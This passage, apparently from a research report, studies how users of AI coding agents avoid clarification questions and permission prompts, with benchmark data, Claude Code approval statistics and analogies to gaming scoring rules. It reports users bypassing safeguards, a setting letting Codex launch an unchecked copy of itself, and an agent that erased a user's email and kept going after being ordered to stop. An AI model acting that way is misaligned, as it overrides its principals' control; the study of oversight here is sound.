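| Model | Missed: neutral | Missed: moderate | Missed: strong | Needless: neutral | Needless: moderate | Needless: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 42% | 18% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0% | 24% | 36% |
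| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 90% | 66% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 83% | 94% | 30% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 9% | 6% | 46% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When encouraged to ask, Claude Sonnet 3.5 behaved roughly like a model with a higher threshold, missing far fewer gaps but asking more needless questions. Under strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 missed fewer gaps and also asked fewer needless questions. Llama asked about nearly everything once encouraged, Deepseek-v2 asked less the more the instruction urged it to ask, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Li and colleagues, who trained a model to ask, had similar trouble with prompting alone. Their prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

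These models are old now, and all three instructions encourage questions, whereas a user who wants fewer interruptions would discourage them. The nearest evidence on that kind of instruction is from 2026. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model playing 44 different characters reworded each task and answered the agent's questions. On tasks such as sending a message or making a booking, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review things first, and in 16% where the user told the agent to act.

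Most of this large gap is appropriate, since an agent should check with a user who asks it to. The simulated users' requests also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a single phrase. But it shows that what the user says about permission strongly affects whether current agents ask. Agents still vary greatly in how often they ask. On the same kind of task, Grok 4.6 asked in 2.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 53.5%.

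The effect of a phrase also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its context and runs its tools. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's coding tool and 10.5% inside another, OpenCode. They suspect OpenAI's tool makes asking the user a more obvious option. A wording that stops an agent from asking in one product may therefore not do so in another that uses the same model.

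### What silence costs

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the summarised problems, success rates rose by up to 74% compared with agents that couldn't ask. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it achieved with the full descriptions. Llama 3.1's was only 54% of its own full-description rate, partly because its questions were too general to get useful details.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which missing details do the most harm. They ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, with and without gaps in the instructions, for 20,160 runs in total. The average rate of asking was between 8.5% and 10.7% in three of the harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth. Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions, 12.5% when the goal was missing, and 19.4% when important context was missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions,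 so a run could count as a failure even if the agent sensibly stopped to ask.

When the instructions left out restrictions on what the agent could do, success fell to zero, partly because the scoring held agents to rules that nobody had told them about. Agents finished the job 77.5% of the time, slightly more often than with complete instructions, but kept within the missing restrictions in only 4.7% of runs. To estimate the value of the questions agents did ask, the researchers replaced the result of each run containing a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. Estimated success rose by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the restrictions were missing.

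This suggests that users can game the rule without lying. If a user knows that colleagues must approve a deletion but doesn't mention it, the agent will probably finish the job without asking, and the record will contain nothing untrue.

When an agent doesn't ask about missing details, a user could easily mistake its report for a good answer to the intended question. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from questions given to three deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. The agents mostly gave no sign of noticing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports met the original need less well, but the citations supported the claims about as often as with the full questions.

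Asking more questions does not always help, however. In *PersonaCUABench*, forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question left completion of the reworded tasks almost unchanged, at 42.1% compared with 43.4% without this requirement. On the original requests for actions, which were already complete, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, largely because the simulated user sometimes answered with invented constraints that the agent then obeyed. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, while the burden on users grows. Some users who suppress questions will therefore lose nothing by it, and may reasonably conclude that suppressing them works.

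### A published phrase that obtains more thought

Users can learn some phrases from the developer. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router sent each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned for longer. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools and the user's explicit intent, such as "think hard about this" in the prompt. OpenAI also told paid users that typing something like this would ensure that the system used reasoning. The *GPT-5 System Card* gives the same example.

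The router passed requests to a stronger model rather than to a person, so it was not a deferral rule in the full sense. But it also had to decide which requests deserved more resources, and the developer published wording that would get a request passed to the stronger model. To manipulate the router, a user had to add four words and wait longer for a response.

Whether typing the phrase counts as gaming depends on the router's purpose. If the router is meant to find hard questions, a user who adds the phrase to an easy one changes the rule's input without making the question harder. The phrase is an honest instruction if the router is meant to give people the treatment they want. OpenAI had both purposes in mind, since it listed complexity and intent as separate inputs. Its announcement gave no figures on how many people used the phrase or how often they added it to easy questions, and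 GPT-5 is no longer its latest model.

### Whether users learn the words

No study seems to have followed users over time to see whether they learn which wordings stop an agent from asking. *Ambig-SWE* and *PersonaCUABench* both used simulated users, who started afresh with each task and so could not learn from earlier interruptions.

Wen and colleagues came closest to studying whether users change their wording to avoid an agent's questions. To find out what real users leave out, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and selected those in which the researcher rewrote a question after seeing an answer. Of 203 pairs of first and final versions, 176 had new information in the final one, most often a limit on the scope or a more precise technical term. These users were honestly clarifying their requests in response to answers, not trying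 to avoid the agent's questions. The study also compared versions only within a single conversation, so it can't show whether anyone worded their next request differently from the start.

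## How users of coding agents avoid permission prompts

Users of coding agents can avoid permission prompts by changing the settings. Unlike writing "I've checked these" in a request, which only changes the input to a deferral rule, changing a setting changes the rule itself. Rewording a request would not work in Claude Code's manual mode, which asks before most edits and commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces the permission rules, not the model, so instructions in a request affect what the agent tries to do but not what it may do without asking.

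### Approving everything, allow-rules and turning prompts off

The simplest way to stop thinking about prompts is to approve them all. The agent still defers, but the user's answer no longer depends on the proposed action, so each prompt takes time without preventing anything.

A user can also create a standing allow-rule, often with one keypress. When Claude Code wants to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the prompt offers an option not to ask again for any command that starts that way. Claude Code saves the rule with the project and applies it in later sessions. A rule for `git log` only lets the agent read a project's history, while one for everything starting with `git` also lets it delete branches. A rule for everything starting with `python` allows nearly anything, because a Python script can delete files, send data or run other programs.

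Finally, the user can turn prompts off. Claude Code calls this bypassing permissions, and Anthropic advises people to do it only in isolated environments, such as virtual machines, where the agent can't cause damage. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a setting that turns off approval prompts but can leave on the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent's commands can reach. A user with prompts off may therefore have no protection, or may be relying on a sandbox, which doesn't depend on the user staying attentive. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that approving commands automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

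*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) looked at five commercial agents and found that users who didn't want to approve actions by hand could often choose only between turning review off and relying on an automatic reviewer they had little or no control over.

### How many users change the rule

Anthropic published figures on these habits in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would replace prompts as the default. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

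Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that allow nearly as much, such as the one for `python`. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of users with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who writes a rule writes one with practically no limits.

In the 62% figure, a person who once clicked "don't ask again" for `npm test` counts the same as one who never sees a prompt. The 25% figure is closer to a measure of current habits. But it counts sessions, so heavy users influence it more, and some of those sessions presumably ran in the isolated environments for which Anthropic recommends the setting.

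A 97% approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself either, because most prompts concern harmless actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have needed a person's approval in manual mode. OpenAI's automated reviewer refused seven of these and approved the other 99%, and a careful person might have approved about as many.

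The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan is a draft that a user may reject just because another approach seems better. Still, the 39% shows that users don't agree to everything an agent proposes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Permission prompts mostly concern the second kind of decision, which users have largely delegated.

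Experienced users and users of agents other than Claude Code also set broad permission rules. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person's settings let Codex, without asking, start another copy of itself with its checks turned off.

The security company UpGuard (2026) examined the rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had made public on GitHub. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python script and 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files, while only 1.1% forbade anything. Developers don't usually publish these files, so the sample may not be typical. UpGuard also notes that Claude Code proposes rules when a user keeps approving similar actions, and that the proposed rules can cover a command with any arguments. A broad rule may therefore be a suggestion that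 the user accepted without much thought.

The options in a prompt seem to strongly affect which permissions users grant. In a study of 16 people, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts and only three read prompts carefully. Participants granted limited-scope permissions 46.3% of the time with a prototype designed to offer them, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. So some users who grant unlimited permission would accept a narrower one if it were as easy to choose.

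### Whether people notice a dangerous command

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, mentioned earlier, examined whether users who approve nearly everything would notice the rare prompt that they should refuse. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced a real permission prompt with one showing a dangerous command. The command was only text, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

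The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check allowed. Having these testers review the commands that the check allowed would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The check's catch rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. As the catch rate falls, a prompt is worth showing only for actions with greater expected harm (the chance of an error times the damage it would do). If a reviewer catches 17% of errors, the expected harm from acting without asking has to be about six times the burden of a prompt to justify asking. At 5%, it has to be 20 times the burden. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the damage from that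 action therefore has to be about 600 times the burden of a prompt in the first case and 2,000 times in the second.

Anthropic calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue." Fatigue could plausibly explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, not understood the command, or not cared much about a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous prompt came at a random point in the session, so the testers who saw it late may also have differed from those who saw it early.

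The artificial setting probably made people look worse than they are, since testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and it used the result to justify making that product the default. In an earlier post, Anthropic was more cautious, calling the switch to the automated check "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action manually.

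Anthropic's data from real work is consistent with the tester study. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, a model graded the sessions.

People were much more alert in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

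The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of them concerned something outside the task. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among a long run of ordinary ones. People probably read prompts less carefully when they rarely find anything to object to, as in real coding sessions.

Another group in Yan's study set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and "allow" for only ten, so they were not trying to avoid prompts. Yet 60% of the actions outside the task went ahead in this group, nearly always because the user said yes when asked, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. The group with rules saw fewer prompts, about 11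 instead of 18, so the number of prompts can't explain why they approved more. Reducing prompts may relieve fatigue, but it doesn't guarantee that people will examine those that remain.

### From approving actions to watching the agent

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy gives a more favourable picture of experienced users. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (the agent's work between receiving a message and stopping) that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

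Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention. But they may not be watching more closely either, because their turns may contain more actions. In Anthropic's study of expertise, each prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and 12 in expert ones. If new and experienced users differ by as much, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133, which would suggest slightly less attention per action. This is only a rough calculation, because expertise in that study meant knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code.

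Many interruptions also have nothing to do with safety. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. If so, auto-approval rises with experience partly because less trusting users stopped using the agent sooner.

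Independent evidence suggests that some users become careless about permission prompts, but many still oversee agents in other ways. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. But 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, and 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they probably overstated how carefully they check.

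One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. Testing afterwards is a form of monitoring, but a test of whether the code works may not reveal that the agent also deleted a colleague's branch.

### Gaming, fatigue or a sensible change of method

Some of this behaviour meets the definition of gaming. When a user clicks "don't ask again", the program records standing consent to a whole family of commands. If the user clicked only to get rid of the prompt, that record doesn't reflect any change in the user's judgement of those commands. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

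But the developer offers these settings openly, and people who work alone on their own machines are entitled to decide how much risk to take. Calling it gaming makes more sense when an employer set the rule or a mistake would harm coworkers. There is little evidence that users loosen the rules more in those cases. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. This may reflect concern for coworkers, but users can also lose their jobs over mistakes at work.

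Turning prompts off can be sensible. Suppose one prompt in a hundred should be refused and each takes ten seconds to read. A careful user then spends nearly 17 minutes reading for every bad action stopped. This is worthwhile if the action would wipe a shared database, but not if it would overwrite a file the user can restore in a minute.

Watching the agent instead of approving each action works only if the user can step in before the damage or undo it afterwards. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher had instructed an agent to check with her before it acted. The agent started erasing her actual email anyway, and carried on after she ordered it to stop. Even an attentive user can be too late to stop a fast, irreversible action, so replacing approval with monitoring makes most sense in a sandbox or a project with good backups.

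*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents. In 80 of them (28%) the user had auto-approved actions, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. These numbers don't show how risky auto-approval is, because nobody files a report when nothing goes wrong. The 28% is close to the share of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts off (25%), but the two figures cover different agents and users.

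Habit and fatigue seem to best explain why people approve prompts without reading them, and a sensible change of method probably explains some of the auto-approval by experienced users. Deliberate gaming has the weakest support, mainly because the published figures don't show who would bear the harm.

### Data that would tell them apart

To measure fatigue, a developer could insert harmless test prompts at random points in the real work of users who have agreed to take part. If fatigue is the main problem, users should spend less time on each prompt and miss more tests as a session goes on, then recover after a break. If they miss just as many at the start of the day, habit or poor understanding is the more likely cause.

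To test whether users who auto-approve actions are monitoring the agent instead, researchers would need to count interruptions per action, separate those that corrected a mistake from the rest, and record whether each interruption came before any lasting damage. Users who are monitoring should catch planted mistakes in auto-approved sessions at least as often as users who approve each action. Users who are monitoring should also keep prompts on, or use a sandbox, when an action would be hard to undo.

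Comparing the same person's settings on private and shared projects is useful for identifying gaming. Employers can disable Claude Code's bypass mode. Users who then write rules that allow every Python command are evading their employer's restriction, whether because they are tired of prompts or because they don't expect to bear the losses.

The switch to automated review as the default in August 2026 offers another test of why users bypass permissions. Automated review removes most prompts but still checks risky actions, and it ignores the broadest allow-rules. Users who only wanted fewer interruptions have little reason to leave it, so those who go back to bypassing permissions outside an isolated environment are more likely to be avoiding the check itself. Some will have left because the check blocked harmless work, and Anthropic could identify them by looking at what the check had blocked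 just before they switched.

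## How people respond to filters, triage and disclosed scoring rules

Anthropic's figures on permission settings can't separate the effect of knowing a rule from other differences between users. A field experiment in Kenya avoided this problem by telling the rule to randomly chosen people. It is the strongest causal evidence on what happens when people learn a rule, although the rule scored phone use and no AI agent was involved.

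### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, modelled their experiment on digital credit apps, which decide how much to lend people based on how they use their phones. Borrowers have a reason to game these apps, and the paper cites a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

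In Nairobi, 1,557 adults installed the team's own app, which recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and how often they charged the battery. Each week the app offered a "challenge" that paid up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $10. The plan the team filed with the AEA RCT Registry, a registry of economics experiments, already specified that participants would differ in how much they knew about the rule.

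In some weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which showed the researchers how people normally used their phones. In others, the app paid for one behaviour at a random rate, for example 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. Some rates were negative, so people lost money for each text or call. In the last part of the study, the app paid people based on what it guessed about them, such as whether they had a high income.

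The researchers used the random rates to estimate manipulation costs. Suppose that changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs someone ½cd², and that each action earns b. The person then does best by choosing d = b/c. The researchers set b and observed d, and so could work out c. Each extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week on average, though with a wide margin of error. The response grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as the formula predicts, but people seemed to react less to penalties than to rewards.

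With payments in US cents, c was 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 6.04 for the number of different people who text you. It therefore cost a typical person about 2 cents to send ten extra texts in a week, 24 cents to make ten extra calls and about $3 to get texts from ten more people. The highest estimates reflect how little people responded to the payment and make no sense as prices. For example, the estimated cost of raising one's average call length by one second was over $15,000, even though anyone can stay on the line a bit longer.

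People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences cause much of the accuracy loss when people game a scoring rule. If everyone sent ten extra texts, the designer could subtract ten from every count and lose no information. But if some people send 40 extra and others none, the count reflects both what the designer wants to measure and how good each person is at gaming.

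### How a rule can shift weight to costly behaviour

For each trait, the researchers built two rules that each used at most three behaviours. They fitted the standard rule to normal behaviour with LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. They used the estimated costs to fit the adjusted rule to the behaviour they expected once people responded to it. The table shows how many cents each action added to or took from the payment when the app was predicting whether someone had a high income.

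| Behaviour | Manipulation cost (c) | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The adjusted rule puts 73% less weight on texts sent but only 13% less on calls, which are about 14 times as hard to fake. It also replaces texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate. It still uses texting because texting carries some information about income even when people game it.

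A simpler defence is to leave out everything that people can easily change. *Strategic Feature Selection*, a paper motivated by US health insurance payments, says that policymakers often do this, but that it is not well understood when this improves predictions. Björkegren and colleagues tried it in simulations, keeping only the half or quarter of behaviours that were hardest to manipulate. These rules were harder to game but left out useful information, and the adjusted rules did better.

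The adjusted rules are slightly less accurate than the standard ones when nobody is gaming. Across all the traits the team tested, the adjusted rules had an average error of $3.74 on normal behaviour, compared with $3.66 for the standard ones. The error is the root mean squared difference between what the app would pay people and what it should have paid them given their true traits.

### What telling people the rule did

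When the app paid people based on its estimate of a trait, some saw only which trait it was estimating and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders showing how much a given number of calls or texts would pay. Nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later got the version without it.

People who had to guess at the formula often guessed wrong. Their behaviour moved in the direction that paid more in only 38.5% of the estimated effects, compared with 75.4% among people who saw the formula. In the high-income challenge, people without the formula sent about 12 more texts a week than normal, which would have reduced their pay, while those who saw it sent about 17 fewer. Neither change was statistically significant, but the overall pattern suggests that people need fairly specific knowledge to game a rule well.

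| Rule | Error when people didn't know the formula | Error when they did |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rules therefore raised their error by 23%. The corresponding figure for the adjusted rules, 9.3%, is also measured against the undisclosed standard rules, so it reflects the combined effect of switching to an adjusted rule and disclosing it. Compared with the adjusted rules' own undisclosed error of $3.71, disclosure raised error by about 11%.

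The 23% figure warrants caution for several reasons. The researchers chose traits partly because the two kinds of rule differed noticeably on them, and they acknowledge that this favours rules that are easy to manipulate. Phone use also predicted income poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation. For income alone, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by under 4%, and the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily have been due to chance.

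A robustness check casts more doubt on whether disclosure makes the standard rules less accurate. Some participants had earlier earned money for a behaviour that later appeared in one of the rules, so they had practised changing it. When the researchers left these people out, the standard rules' error was no longer higher with disclosure ($4.68) than without it ($5.12). This check is noisy, since removing just 14% of the undisclosed observations raised the error from $3.78 to $5.12. Even without these participants, the adjusted rules did 12% better than the standard ones when people knew the formula, close to the 11% advantage in the full sample. The evidence that the adjustment helps is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much disclosure hurts.

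The model also overestimated the error of the standard rules once people knew them, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. For the adjusted rules it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. The researchers conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that it may not need precise estimates of manipulation costs.

A cheaper test partly supports this. The team asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to predict how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. Their answers implied manipulation costs that were generally too low and only weakly correlated with the measured ones (0.30). Rules built from these guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the full experiment's predicted improvement for income, but none for intelligence. The team calculated these results from its model and did not test the survey-based rules on people.

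### New spellings after a ban

Content filters give people a reason to change their words. In 2012, Instagram began restricting tags that people used to share material promoting eating disorders, blocking searches for some and putting warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, analysed 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that members had moved to altered spellings of the restricted tags. The spellings grew more complex over time, and the communities using them showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for the content.

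*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's summary of its own researchers' study, also reports that posts under the altered tags discussed self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community's posts. According to its full headline, banning words makes things worse, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the people who used new spellings may already have been the most unwell or the most committed. The study does show that the ban didn't end the activity and that some of the most worrying posts appeared under tags the ban didn't cover.

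The new spellings probably served a social purpose as well as getting past the filter. In *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied over two million posts from the same kind of community and measured how far each spelling was from the original. Altered spellings became more common and more extreme. Newcomers drove the change by adopting the most extreme forms, and posts with those forms got more likes. If avoiding the filter had been the only aim, a small change that worked would have been enough. The researchers point out that distinctive spelling also helps a community build solidarity and set itself apart from outsiders.

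A habit that began as a way around a rule can continue for social reasons, so its spread doesn't measure how many people are still gaming the rule. People might also keep the new wording after the rule is removed.

### Substitute words on TikTok

People call substitute vocabulary of this kind "algospeak". Steen, Yurechko and Klug interviewed 19 TikTok creators for a 2023 study and collected 70 examples. The creators often had a legitimate complaint. They said the platform ignored context and removed harmless videos, including some about sexuality. They changed their words so that their audience could still find the videos. These creators resemble the qualified applicants in strategic classification who have to inflate their scores to get a decision they deserve. Interviews with 19 people can explain why creators do this, but not how common it is or how well it works.

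The audience may not understand substitute words. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood. It proposes a measure of how far a text can be altered before readers stop understanding it. That limit depends on shared context, so members of a close community can alter their words more than someone addressing strangers can. They can also teach newcomers what the words mean.

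*Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked far-right TikTok videos that spread through shared audio clips and checked which videos and accounts later disappeared. Very few did, even when the sound or text was explicitly hateful. The study suggests this may be because TikTok relies on users to report content. If enforcement is that light, coded posts may survive for the same reason as open ones, so their survival is poor evidence that the code helped them evade moderation. Testing whether it did would require comparing coded and plain versions of the same message.

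Disguising a word on TikTok hides it from the filter but also from some of the audience. An AI agent's user faces a weaker version of this trade-off. Falsely adding "I've checked these" to a request to delete branches doesn't make the task harder to carry out, because the agent still understands which branches to delete.

### Reporting symptoms to be seen sooner

In triage, the reward for gaming is faster human attention. Patients in emergency centres in South Africa's Western Cape have reported symptoms that raised their triage level. The South African Triage Scale combines measurements such as pulse and temperature with a list of complaints, including chest pain, that put a patient in a more urgent category. Patients can claim to have chest pain more easily than they can change a temperature reading.

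The Kenya results might lead a designer to give less weight to what patients say and more to what a nurse can measure. That would be dangerous in triage, because some serious conditions show up first as pain, and missing one heart attack could do more harm than seeing many exaggerators early. The Kenyan app treated overpaying and underpaying someone as equally bad, but a triage system can't treat false alarms and missed emergencies that way, and neither can an agent deciding whether to call a person about an irreversible action.

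It is also hard to tell how much of this is gaming. A frightened patient may describe mild pain as severe and believe it. Even a patient who exaggerates on purpose may be sicker than the original category suggested. If so, the exaggeration corrects a mistake. To separate these cases, a hospital would have to compare what patients said on arrival with what doctors later found. It would also have to look at the people who waited longer as a result, since they bear most of the harm from a false emergency.

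### Staying below the line in Spain

Companies in Spain have the opposite aim. A special unit of the tax agency more closely monitors those that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms clustered just below that line, as the theory of best response predicts.

Researchers can use clustering to measure gaming without identifying which firms did it. They count the firms in narrow bands of reported revenue and fit a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many firms would report each amount if the threshold didn't exist. The excess mass is the number of firms just below the threshold beyond what the curve predicts.

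Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms in each band of €100,000, but the last band below €6 million has 160, an excess of 60. The curve predicts one firm per €1,000, so if the extra firms all came from just above the line, they would normally have filled the first €60,000 above it. The firm that moved furthest therefore cut its reported revenue by about €60,000, and the average cut was about €30,000. There should also be 60 firms missing above the line. If there aren't, something else probably caused the cluster.

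The calculation assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the rule. This assumption can fail at €6 million because people like round numbers, so a researcher should check whether similar clusters appear at other round figures where nothing changes. Some firms near the line may also ignore the rule or be unable to adjust. In that case the firms that do move come from a wider range, and €60,000 understates how far some of them went.

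Excess mass also doesn't show how firms got below the line. A firm can game the rule by hiding sales, or it can actually sell less by turning down orders. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found more clustering in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail. They take this to mean that monitoring and traceable records reinforce each other. Monitoring is more effective when there are documents to check, so firms have more reason to avoid it.

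The same method could work for agents that have numerical limits. If an agent has to ask before spending more than $500, an employer could look for a cluster of purchases around $490, or for large orders split into several small ones. The method would work less well when users game the rule through wording, because a single false sentence might move the agent's confidence score far past the threshold and leave no cluster near it. A smooth distribution of scores would therefore be weak evidence that users aren't gaming the rule.

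### What should carry over to AI agents

A single question takes little of a user's time, but the Kenyan participants changed their behaviour for a few dollars a week, and a phrase that saves one minute can be worth learning if it works every time. The Spanish firms are probably the better guide to cases where an independent reviewer might block the action altogether.

Changing a request takes about as little effort as the easiest behaviour to change in the Kenya study. Typing a false sentence takes a few seconds, roughly like sending a text, and doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. Developers should therefore expect users' statements about themselves to be closer to text counts in how easily they can be manipulated than to the number of people who text a user. The study's lesson about weights should carry over well, and it supports trusting a project's merge records over a user's claim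 that a branch is safe to delete, especially when the record is easy to check, as it usually is for software. Triage gives developers a reason not to ignore users' claims completely, particularly claims that something is dangerous.

Feedback is much faster with agents. The Kenyan participants were paid once a week and Spanish firms report revenue once a year, whereas an agent often asks a question or proceeds within seconds, so a user can try three wordings in a few minutes. Because users don't have to guess for long, the poor guesses of Kenyan participants who hadn't seen the formula are a less reliable guide to how users will behave. Those participants may still resemble people who are new to an agent and have only a vague idea of what makes it stop.

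In Kenya, the app assigned challenges to individuals at random, so people had fairly little to gain from sharing strategies. The Instagram communities passed new spellings on to newcomers, who then altered them further. Users of coding agents can share wordings just as easily. Once a phrase circulates, the gap between skilled and unskilled users may shrink, because copying takes no skill. By the logic of the Kenya study, that could make gaming easier to correct for if nearly everyone used the phrase, because it would then carry almost no information and the designer could ignore it. Correcting for gaming is probably harder earlier, while honest and false uses are still mixed.

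The 23% and 9.3% figures should not carry over to AI agents, because they depend on small payments, linear formulas and traits that phone use barely predicted. The participants also had no reason to care whether the app guessed correctly, whereas an agent's users usually want it to be right. The experiment's design is easier to transfer, since a developer could show the deferral rule to a random half of its users, then compare how often the agent asks each group questions and how often it is wrong when it acts without asking. If informed users get fewer questions but more mistakes, some of them are probably gaming the rule. If mistakes don't increase, they have mostly learned to write clearer requests.

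## What happens when the rule is retrained on changed behaviour

A developer who finds that an agent asks too often or too rarely will usually retune its deferral rule on recent requests. But users worded those requests in response to the old rule, and they will respond to the new one too. Suppose the phrase "I've checked these" stops being good evidence that a deletion is safe, and the developer makes the agent ignore it. Users then move to another phrase, and the developer retunes again. This cycle may never settle, and if it does, the resulting rule may not be a good one.

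Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a theory of such loops. Let θ stand for the rule's settings, such as its escalation threshold, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss when a rule with those settings handles case z. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the mix of cases D(θ) that the developer will receive once people have responded to that rule. The performative risk of a rule is its average loss on the cases it brings about:

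PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ).

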